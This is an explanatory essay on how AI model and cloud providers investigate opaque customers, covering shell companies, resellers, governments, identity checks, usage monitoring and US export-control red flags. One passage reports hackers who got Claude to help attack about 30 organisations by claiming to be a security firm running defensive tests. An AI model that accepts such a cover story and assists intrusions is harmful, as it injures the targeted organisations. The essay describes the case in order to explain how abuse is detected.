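# What counts as adequate due diligence when AI companies sell to opaque customers

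## Customers an AI seller cannot see into

Due diligence is the inquiry a seller makes into a customer before and during a business relationship. Banks do it to keep criminal money out of their accounts, and exporters of weapons and sensitive technology do it to keep their goods out of the wrong hands. AI companies have faced the same problem more recently. These include model providers, which sell access to AI models, usually over the internet, and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, including the specialised chips that train and run AI. Both often deal with opaque customers, meaning buyers whose identity, owners, users or purpose the seller cannot readily establish.

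BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, contrasts two customers who want the same help from an AI model. A genuine security firm may want to find holes in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them, while an unknown buyer in North Korea may want to find them to break in. Their requests could be identical, so a seller could decide which one to serve only by knowing who is asking and why.

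Much of the vocabulary comes from banking. Know your customer, or KYC, means rules or routines for identifying a customer and verifying what it says about itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI computing, traces KYC to the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. It would have large cloud providers apply KYC to anyone who rents computing power above a set threshold. KYC is narrower than due diligence, since a seller can know who a customer is without knowing what that customer is doing. Two terms from export control cover what KYC leaves out. The end user is whoever finally uses a product, and the end use is what they use it for.

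### From the chip to the person at the keyboard

The supply chain for an AI service involves many companies. Designers such as NVIDIA and manufacturers such as TSMC produce the chips, and companies such as Dell and Super Micro build them into servers. The servers go into data centres, many of which belong to cloud providers. Model providers use this computing power to train their models and answer customers' requests, and they sell access directly or through others. Resellers buy access to models or computing power and sell it on. The chain ends with the firms that build applications on the models and the people who use those applications.

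A seller can lose sight of the end user at several of these handovers, beginning with the sale of hardware. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some buyers get NVIDIA's chips from the company itself, some from server builders, and others through distributors. The few large distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. A chip designer can therefore know its distributor well without knowing anything about the company that ends up installing the chips. US export rules hold the designer responsible for a reseller's later diversion of the chips only if the designer had "knowledge" of the plan, a term with a special legal meaning.

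The same problem arises further down the supply chain, when a cloud customer builds a service on rented chips and sells it to others, or when an application company puts thousands of its own users behind one account with a model provider. A seller can ordinarily see its own customer, but it can see that customer's customers only if someone passes the information up.

Outsiders have trouble reconstructing these links too. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They treat the industry as a network because one firm often plays several parts. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and distribute applications. They warn that public documents omit private deals. This is a serious gap for anyone studying opaque customers, who have little reason to announce their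 deals.

### What the seller sees in each form of sale

How much a seller can learn about its customers depends largely on what it sells. Every prompt and answer from a hosted model passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can in principle read them, run automated classifiers over them and cut off an account. It knows far less about who is sending the requests. It sees an account, a means of payment and a stream of requests, many of which come from software. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might oversee AI models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that KYC for large training jobs concerns a few identifiable customers with long commitments, while KYC for everyday model use has to handle a very large number of small automated requests.

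Many customers reach the same models through a cloud provider. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a guide to finding unapproved AI tools inside companies, notes that platforms such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock resell models under the customer's own web subdomain. The customer signs up with the cloud provider, which therefore holds the account file. What the model provider learns about the customer depends on its agreement with the cloud provider, and each firm may wrongly assume that the other has done the checking.

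A cloud provider that rents out chips knows how much each customer uses but, without looking inside the customer's work, little about what it is for. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what providers already record for billing and similar purposes: the type and number of chips, the hours of use, how the chips connect to one another, power draw and network traffic. Patterns in such data can reveal the kind of work under way. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their workloads. Each provider's records also cover only its own service, so a customer can split a large job among several providers and look modest to each. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan's comment on US export controls, makes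 a similar distinction. Ordinary billing tells the provider how much computing each customer consumes, but learning who the end user is takes a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme.

When a model runs on the customer's own network, the seller may have no view of how it is used. The clearest cases are classified government networks, some of which have no connection to the public internet. In a 2026 letter reported by The Next Web, Google employees urged their company to refuse classified work because on such networks harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its model, the company cannot see how it is used and has no technical means of shutting it down. Anthropic had a reason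 to stress this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in how the military could use its technology.

A seller can sometimes see more of a customer's secret work than this. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the government respects the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had an interest in describing the arrangement favorably, because it was defending a deal that Anthropic had not reached, and outsiders cannot easily check a classified system. Still, the two accounts suggest that how much the seller can see depends more on where the model runs and who operates the safeguards than on whether the work is secret.

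The last form is hardly a sale, since some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, for anyone to download. *Detecting Shadow AI* observes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can then run the model on a private computer with no external traffic. The developer has no account to suspend and no requests to inspect. If a hosting company runs the weights on its own machines, that company can see what a model provider would have seen. For all other users, the developer has to do its checks before publication, and it can check only the model because there is no customer yet.

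### Four kinds of opaque customer

A shell company exists mainly on paper, so a seller has to look for its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The US Department of Commerce, in a proposed rule on know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud providers, defines a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 per cent of it. The control test matters when ownership is widely split. If five partners each held a fifth of a company, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the seller would have to find out who actually controls it.

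Some front companies have a building as well as paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI servers to China. When inspectors were due, the conspirators allegedly filled a facility with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

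A foreign subsidiary may be a real business with its own staff and still act for a parent that the seller would refuse. The customer form shows a company in one country, while the decisions, and perhaps the users, are in another. For instance, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those parents are famous, so the connection is easy to spot. It is harder to spot when a subsidiary has an unfamiliar name and an undisclosed parent.

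A reseller can be open about itself and still hide its customers from the AI company. The user sends a request to a relay, a service that passes requests on to a model provider. The relay picks an upstream service, forwards the request and returns the answer, so the provider sees the relay's account and not the user's. Such services attract people who want lower prices or easier payment, or who live where the provider does not sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell access in restricted regions on the middleman's own credentials and do not disclose their upstream route. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. The services were well enough known that code from 187 academic papers pointed to them. Relays also sell access to newer models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20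 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, though its sample included services that sell openly and charge full price.

Unlike other opaque customers, governments are usually known to the seller, but they withhold how they use the model. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the US military's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept, which published the article, had to sue to get the documents, and many were heavily redacted. The companies knew far more about these contracts than the public did, but a seller cannot learn from a contract for "warfighting" or logistics prototypes what an analyst on a classified network asks the model on a given day. Disagreements over use are also hard to settle. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off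 Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off the company's models.

### Five steps of due diligence

Suppose a biology laboratory, registered a few months ago, asks a cloud provider for a large block of AI chips. The provider's first task is to identify the customer. Avellar and Grunewald set out what a thorough file would contain when a company buys chips, and it would serve for renting them too:

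- the legal name, registration number and address
- parent companies, beneficial owners and the size of their holdings
- directors and senior executives
- the intended use and the location of the computers
- a signed statement ruling out military use or weapons of mass destruction

The provider then has to verify these statements. It can compare them with a public business registry and screen the names against government lists, such as the Entity List of organisations that US exporters may not freely supply. Avellar and Grunewald report that chip exporters mostly collect documents from the customer and only sometimes check them against outside records. Without those checks, the seller relies on documents written by the customer, which may be a laboratory with something to hide.

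The provider next checks whether the order fits its stated purpose, such as whether a laboratory of this size, in this field, needs so many chips. An order that looks far too big is a red flag, a fact about a customer or deal that suggests a forbidden user or use and calls for inquiry. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a new research grant. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing declared use with line of business as low in effectiveness on its own, because a capable adversary can set up or buy a front company whose business justifies heavy computing. They based this rating on judgement rather than testing.

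Once the laboratory is a customer, the provider monitors it. A cloud provider can compare the chips' running hours and pattern of use with the project the customer described, and a model provider can look for suspicious patterns in prompts and answers. Monitoring carries risks that a single check before the sale does not. BlueDot Impact notes that linking people's verified identities to their prompts could expose very private material.

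Finally, the seller acts on what it has found. It can refuse the sale, suspend the account or report the customer to the authorities, as banks do when they file a suspicious activity report.

This routine fails at a different point for each of the four kinds of opaque customer. With a shell company, verification can fail because the papers may be in order and still not reveal who is behind it. With an undisclosed parent, the provider identifies a genuine company but misses the one that owns it. A reseller can pass every check on itself while the end users, whose purposes matter, never appear in the file. A secretive government is simple to identify and verify, but the seller may learn nothing about its purpose beyond what the contract states.

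### Four answers to how hard a seller must look

AI companies largely decide for themselves how deeply to investigate customers. They write their own terms, check the identity of some customers and watch for abuse. Under export controls, a seller that finds a red flag is expected to resolve it before going ahead with the sale. The banking standard calls for banks to identify a customer's owners, grade the risk, keep monitoring the customer and report suspicious activity. Arms exporters need a government's permission before they export, and officials may check after delivery that the goods are where they should be.

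These answers differ on whether any check can expose a customer that is trying to hide, which warning signs should end a sale and which should only prompt another question, and how the threat of liability changes how thoroughly firms investigate.

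## What AI companies do now: their own terms, identity checks and monitoring of use

Within the limits of sanctions and export law, AI companies set their own terms for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading American models, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon run cloud services. All five use much the same tools, but they disagree about whom to check, and most of all about whether a customer's ownership matters.

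### Where the customer is

OpenAI publishes a list of the places where customers may use its API, the interface that other firms' software uses to send requests to its models. It may block or suspend anyone who uses the service, or offers it to others, anywhere else. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It includes Singapore, as well as Myanmar, Sudan and Libya. The last three are under US arms embargoes, so the list does not simply follow the US government's view of which countries are dangerous.

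Anthropic's commercial terms require business customers and their users to comply with its usage policy and its list of supported regions. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for companies using Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud service for AI, contained the same kind of regional limit. These rules formally cover end users with whom Anthropic has no direct contact. They give Anthropic grounds to cut off a customer once it learns of a breach, but they don't help it detect one.

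A country list applies to every customer, but it checks only where the customer appears to be, so a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer in another country, can get around it. The list also binds only the company that wrote it. In 2024, when OpenAI moved to block users in China, Microsoft said that customers in Hong Kong could use OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Azure had already been serving the models there without OpenAI's official support.

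### Who owns the customer

A company in an unsupported country can register a subsidiary in a supported one. Anthropic tried to close that route in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a place where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. The ban expressly includes firms more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. If a Beijing group owns a Cayman Islands holding company that owns a Singapore firm, Anthropic will not serve the Singapore firm.

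Chinese law can oblige a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that such a company would find this hard to resist wherever it operated and whatever its staff preferred. By this reasoning, a subsidiary might use Claude to build things that ended up serving the military, or for distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

The ban also covers organisations that reach Claude through other companies' clouds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. He expected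 a modest commercial effect at first because large Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models.

The rule has gaps even as written. The 50 per cent test counts only companies' holdings, so a firm owned by one individual Chinese investor, or one in which a Chinese group holds 40 per cent and appoints the board, is covered only by the vaguer wording on control. Employees who sign up with their own credit cards are even harder to detect. In July 2026 Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relayed a Financial Times investigation into how Chinese firms had kept using Claude. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. Ant, the payments group affiliated with Alibaba, had given employees corporate accounts tied to its Singapore entity. Other firms had used foreign subsidiaries'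 access through Microsoft's Azure. Reportedly, none of this broke American or Chinese law, though all of it broke Anthropic's terms.

Ant's accounts are the most awkward of these for Anthropic. A personal subscription hides the user's employer, but the ownership rule was meant to stop corporate accounts linked to the Singapore arm of a famous Chinese group. Anthropic has since been looking for indirect signs, such as the time zone on a user's computer, and acting against relays that use overseas accounts. It has also admitted that the ban is hard to enforce, according to *OpenAI і Google продавали ШІ китайським компаніям із чорного списку Пентагону* in the Ukrainian business newspaper Економічна правда.

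### Which documents a customer must show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for proof of identity. OpenAI began checking organisations as a condition for using its newest models. In April 2025 Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* described Verified Organization status, which an organisation could get with one person's government-issued ID. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This check confirmed that a real person was behind the account but established very little about the organisation.

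OpenAI has since added checks on the business itself. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells applicants to be ready to provide a legal name, an address, a registration or tax number, official documents and a description of their current or intended use of the service. OpenAI may compare these with official registries and run what it calls compliance or risk screening. Some products require a business check, some an identity check and some both. An applicant that fails can still use whatever it already had access to. The check therefore limits the further access an unverified customer can get, but a suspicious customer keeps its existing access unless OpenAI catches it through monitoring.

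Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. It may ask for them when a customer wants certain capabilities, as part of routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images.

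Anthropic does not list owners among the information an organisation must supply, even though its rule depends on ownership. It may look them up itself, since a registration number leads to a registry entry and some registries, including Singapore's, record shareholders. But a subsidiary with an undisclosed parent further up the ownership chain could answer every listed question truthfully.

In November 2026 Anthropic updated its policy, and users began to report new checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* collected their reports, which are inconsistent. One subscriber said that a review had accepted a Chinese passport and that Anthropic had later revoked access anyway. Another passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. Anthropic's rule for individuals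 is based on location, not citizenship, so the different outcomes may reflect location data that the users did not mention, but nobody outside the company can tell.

### Vetted access to the riskiest capabilities

The companies approve customers before giving them access to the capabilities that worry them most, which reverses the usual order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release, to only about 40 organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

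OpenAI chose to admit more people and give them different levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described new tiers in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which more thorough verification unlocks more powerful tools. The top tier came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned defensive work, and it weighs the intended use and the risk as well as identity. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Google also reserves a cyber model for vetted defenders, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum Group on OpenAI's later flagship.

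Under these schemes, companies come closest to asking what a cautious seller would want to know, because they ask customers about their purpose. But the schemes cover only a small group of customers, many of whom were never opaque. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the participants. Approving such companies doesn't show how the vetting would work for a six-month-old security consultancy with two employees, which might be a real start-up or a front.

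According to VPNCentral, OpenAI may restrict some capabilities even for approved customers when it cannot see how they use them. One example is zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers.

### Watching what customers do

Monitoring also covers customers who have never shown an identity document. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. The company may then refer a suspicious account to investigators, and it can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. The amount of human review depends on the service. Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock described abuse detection as fully automated, with no human reading of prompts. Microsoft's documentation from the same period provided for human review of flagged material on Azure, but let approved customers apply to switch off that review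 and the data storage it relied on.

Amazon also had first-time users of Claude on Bedrock describe their intended use in a form. According to its 2025 documentation, customers got access as soon as they submitted it. A form like that can give a company grounds for ending a contract if the answers prove false, but this one cannot have screened anyone out.

The best evidence for monitoring comes from a case that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed a suspicious pattern of activity in September 2025, investigated for ten days, and banned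 accounts as it identified them.

Monitoring deserves credit for finding attackers whose cover story had worked on the model, but by then they had already got into some of their targets. Reports of this kind describe only the abusers that a company caught and chose to write about, so readers can learn from them how abusers behave but not what share of abusers the companies miss. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports, and Just Security notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed distillation campaigns in February 2026.

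### The Singapore sales

In July 2026, the Financial Times first reported OpenAI's and Google's sales to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that the US government accuses of links to the Chinese military. Alibaba was challenging its listing in a US court as "arbitrary and capricious".

The sales were legal. The 1260H list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy and does not forbid American firms from selling to the companies on it. Export controls apply to particular organisations, places and products, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explained, and they mostly did not cover Singapore. Washington had restricted access to a few of the most advanced models but had no general ban on Chinese-headquartered companies using American AI software. The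 subsidiaries could therefore sign contracts in Singapore that their parents could not sign at home.

OpenAI said it blocks direct access from China but accepts some Chinese-owned customers in countries where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). It also said it suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba after finding signs of distillation, and reported them to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it.

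Google's defence was weaker. It said that its AI services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Google also said geographical limits alone could not prevent distillation, because sophisticated users can get round them. That is true, but it is a reason to check more than geography, and Google did not say what else it had checked about these three customers.

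Anthropic would have refused all three under its ownership rule. But in June it told Congress that Alibaba had reached Claude through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI gave Alibaba's affiliates access and says it caught them misbehaving, so its safeguards failed with the same group in a different way.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about where the danger lies. OpenAI looks for it in how customers use its models, where distillation leaves traces because it takes a great many requests. Anthropic worries more that a subsidiary might do ordinary work with the model and later have to hand the results to the state, which could not be detected from its prompts. Ownership is better evidence than any amount of monitoring if such a transfer is the main risk, but monitoring is at least as good if the main risk is distillation. The Financial Times report strengthened calls in Washington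 for controls on AI models similar to those on advanced chips.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft had to investigate the Israeli military's use of its services, although the customer's ownership was never in question. Early that year the Guardian, the Associated Press and other outlets reported that the military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza, and some Microsoft employees protested. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, for further fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

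In the same statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices. It also said it could not see into the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its finding therefore left out a large part of the ministry's computing. Microsoft added that militaries typically use their own or defence contractors' software for surveillance, and that it had not provided the ministry with any such software.

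On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft's May statement could have been accurate and still missed this, because the unit needed only storage and general-purpose services from Microsoft, not surveillance software. Because the servers were Microsoft's own, the company could not say that the activity was out of its sight. Nine days after the report, it announced a second review, under the law firm Covington & Burling.

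Microsoft's privacy commitments barred the reviewers from the customer's files, so they worked from the company's own records, including financial accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said these records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting and showed that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some services for one unit of the ministry, citing its rule against helping with mass surveillance of civilians, and continued its other business with the ministry.

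Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources included people outside Microsoft who knew things the company did not. But some of the evidence that settled the matter was in Microsoft's own records. The first review had looked broadly at whether the technology was harming people. The Guardian's reporting identified a specific unit, type of data and country, which made it possible to interpret the billing records. A seller can ask why a defence ministry needs so much storage in the Netherlands even if it cannot read the ministry's files.

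### Should the companies decide for themselves?

The first argument for company discretion is that monitoring use can reveal what documents miss. Documents describe a customer at the time it applies, and a determined adversary can prepare them. It is harder to look like an ordinary user while running a large distillation campaign or breaking into 30 organisations. The hackers who posed as a security firm might well have passed a document check if they had registered such a firm, but Anthropic found them through their activity. On this view, companies should put extra effort into monitoring rather than collecting certificates.

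Companies can also act faster than governments. A model provider can cancel an account within hours of finding abuse, without a court order or proof of a crime, and can change its classifiers as soon as abusers change their methods. A government would have to write a rule, which would be based on outdated methods. In practice, companies' speed has varied. Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts while still investigating. Microsoft took seven weeks from the Guardian's report to disable the services, and the newspaper reported that the unit had already moved its data out by then.

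A rule based on ownership would turn away a programmer in Singapore who may only want to fix an invoicing system, because the employer has a Chinese parent, but admit a company that an intelligence service had set up with no Chinese shareholder. Anthropic could reply that it never claimed to measure intent, since its concern is what a parent company or a state could compel a subsidiary to do. That answers the objection about the programmer but not the one about the intelligence service, so an ownership rule also needs monitoring.

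These are good reasons to let companies investigate in their own way, but weaker reasons to let each company set its own standard, because a customer that one seller refuses can go to another. Anthropic turned away Alibaba's subsidiaries from September 2025, and OpenAI and Google served them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic expected to lose some business to competitors. According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 planned to move its archive to Amazon's cloud. A refusal may therefore only inconvenience the customer, while the stricter seller loses business.

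Companies' own interests also influence what they look for. OpenAI suspended the Alibaba-linked users over distillation, which directly threatens its business. The parent company's alleged military ties, which concerned the Pentagon, had not led to a suspension. Anthropic gave up revenue, although its rule also keeps out rivals that might copy its models. These interests don't make either decision wrong, but they suggest that companies will give less attention to harm to third parties than to harm to themselves unless someone outside insists, as the US government did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to a model by nationality.

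AI companies publish little that outsiders could use to audit their identity checks. As of 12 November 2026, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed as a result. OpenAI tells rejected applicants that it will not give further details of a decision. A full explanation would help the next impostor, but without more information outsiders cannot compare the companies' checks or count the customers they wrongly accept or reject. Journalists revealed Ant's corporate accounts, the Singapore sales and Unit 8200's archive.

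## The export-control standard: resolve every warning sign before selling

Companies that sell advanced chips abroad must follow export controls, which are laws on what goods and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. The regulations apply to products as well as sellers. An American chip remains subject to them after it leaves the country, and they also cover some foreign-made products that contain American parts or derive from American technology. In principle, a customer that one distributor turns away should therefore face the same rules at the next.

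### Item, destination, end user and end use

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* begins with the item and its destination. The seller first finds the item's code on the Commerce Control List. It can ask BIS for a ruling, but if it chooses a code itself and gets it wrong, it still needs any licence the right code requires. The seller then looks up the destination in a country chart, where a mark in the relevant cell means that the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies.

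In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations where advanced chips need a licence. The agency sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files certain reports.

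The rules on end users and end uses cover everything subject to the regulations, including products not on the Control List. An ordinary office server can need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or plans to use it in a nuclear weapons programme.

The last of the EAR's ten general prohibitions forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. As the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) notes, it can apply to a company that uses an illegally exported item or a bank that finances the deal, as well as to the seller. A seller's liability under it depends heavily on what the seller knows, and an opaque customer controls most of the relevant facts.

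### What it means to know

Under section 772.1 of the regulations, as quoted by BIS, knowledge of a circumstance includes not only certainty or near-certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others.

Suppose a distributor is selling 50 AI servers to a trading company in Dublin. If the buyer's engineer writes that the servers will go on to Shenzhen, the distributor has actual knowledge. If the buyer won't name an installation site, wants delivery to a freight forwarder and asks for power cables that fit Chinese sockets, the distributor may be aware of a high probability that the servers will go to China. If a sales manager notices these signs and tells staff to stop asking questions, officials can infer that awareness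 from the instruction. A general belief that smugglers like to use trading companies would probably not be enough, because it is weak evidence about this particular buyer.

The standard comes from anti-bribery law. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, the same "high probability" language has been in the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988, where it helps prosecutors pursue companies whose agents pay bribes for them. It has been in the export rules since 1996. The blog sums up the test as "What did you really think was happening?" The definition gives no percentage for "high".

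### From a red flag to a decision

BIS explains how to act under this definition in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the regulations. Unlike the banking rules of the same name, the guidance does not tell a seller to identify and verify every customer. If nothing in the information that reaches the seller looks abnormal, BIS says the seller has "no affirmative duty" to look beyond what the customer tells it, unless a specific rule requires more.

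A red flag gives the seller a duty to inquire about the end use, the end user and the final destination. Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio orders 200 AI servers for use in the United States. A domestic sale needs no licence, but the seller would break the law if it knew that the servers were bound for China. The order does not fit the buyer's business, so the seller has to ask about it. The importer replies that it is opening a data centre. A lease, an electricity contract and the names of the first tenants would help explain the order, but a signed letter repeating the claim would not.

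The seller must then review all the information again and decide whether the answers explain the red flag. If they do, it may go ahead. If it sells without a satisfactory explanation, officials may conclude that it had knowledge. A seller that still has reasons for concern can either drop the sale or send the facts to the agency, usually as a licence application, and wait.

The guidance also forbids self-blinding, the export rules' term for wilful blindness. The agency's example is a company that has its salespeople tell customers not to discuss where a product is going. Such a policy doesn't protect a company from liability and will usually count against it. Officials can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm, even if senior managers don't know, so the company needs a way for a worried salesperson or installer to report the facts to someone senior with the authority to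 stop the order.

BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", yet it also tells sellers they have a duty to check out red flags. These statements are consistent because of the definition of knowledge. A seller can be penalized for making a forbidden sale with knowledge, and an unresolved red flag is evidence that it had that knowledge.

By January 2026 the supplement listed 29 examples of red flags. The older ones apply to almost any trade, such as a buyer who is vague about the end use, offers cash for something expensive, or turns down routine installation, or a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers. The newer ones deal with customers that change their names or hide behind other companies. They include a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a firm on the Entity List, a new customer asking for a product that the seller had designed for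 a firm now on that list, and a distributor ordering equipment that only a factory could use, which leaves the real owner unknown.

### The 2025 red flags for advanced chips

In May 2025 the agency published a further list for sellers of AI chips and the servers that contain them. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has eleven red flags, which fall into four groups:

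- **Buying history.** The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US restrictions began, or it received some and then greatly increased its purchases.
- **Address and public presence.** The customer gives only a home address for an order too big for personal use. It has little or no online presence, or its English and foreign-language websites differ in suspicious ways. The named recipient is a business, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder, that would not need so many chips. The supposed end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company. The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with someone on a US restricted-party list.
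- **Country and parent.** The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence, or the seller cannot find out where the chips will go or where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- **The computing site.** The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment, or a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

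Read literally, the two flags on buying history cover almost every customer, because every AI company founded since October 2022 meets the first, and most older buyers of AI chips meet the second by having increased their purchases since then. The flags can hardly be a reason to suspect fraud every time. In practice, they mean that a seller of advanced chips should ask nearly every customer, including those inside the United States, at least a few questions, so it can seldom rely on the general rule that it may take a customer at its word.

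The red flag on unknown parents matters most for opaque customers. It arises when the seller cannot determine whether the customer's parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China), or when the customer refuses to say. The seller does not need evidence that the parent is Chinese. A customer's opacity is therefore itself a red flag, and a lack of evidence against its owners does not clear it.

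A building's power supply is harder to fake than company papers. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, 500 servers need 5 megawatts before cooling, so a building with a 2-megawatt connection cannot run them all. Either the buyer has plans it has not mentioned or the servers are going somewhere else.

### Certificates, attestations and site visits

The same guidance lists seven due diligence actions that companies "should take" for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of partner countries. Three cover when the customer was incorporated, whether its owners or ultimate parent are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and whether its business fits the order.

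Two more steps put the customer on notice. The seller tells it that the chips are subject to US rules and need a licence to be sent to certain countries. The seller also asks for an end-user certification, a signed statement that identifies everyone in the transaction, the end user and the intended use, and promises not to divert the chips to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A customer that signs can no longer claim that it misunderstood the rules, but its signature doesn't prove that the statement is true or that it will keep the promise.

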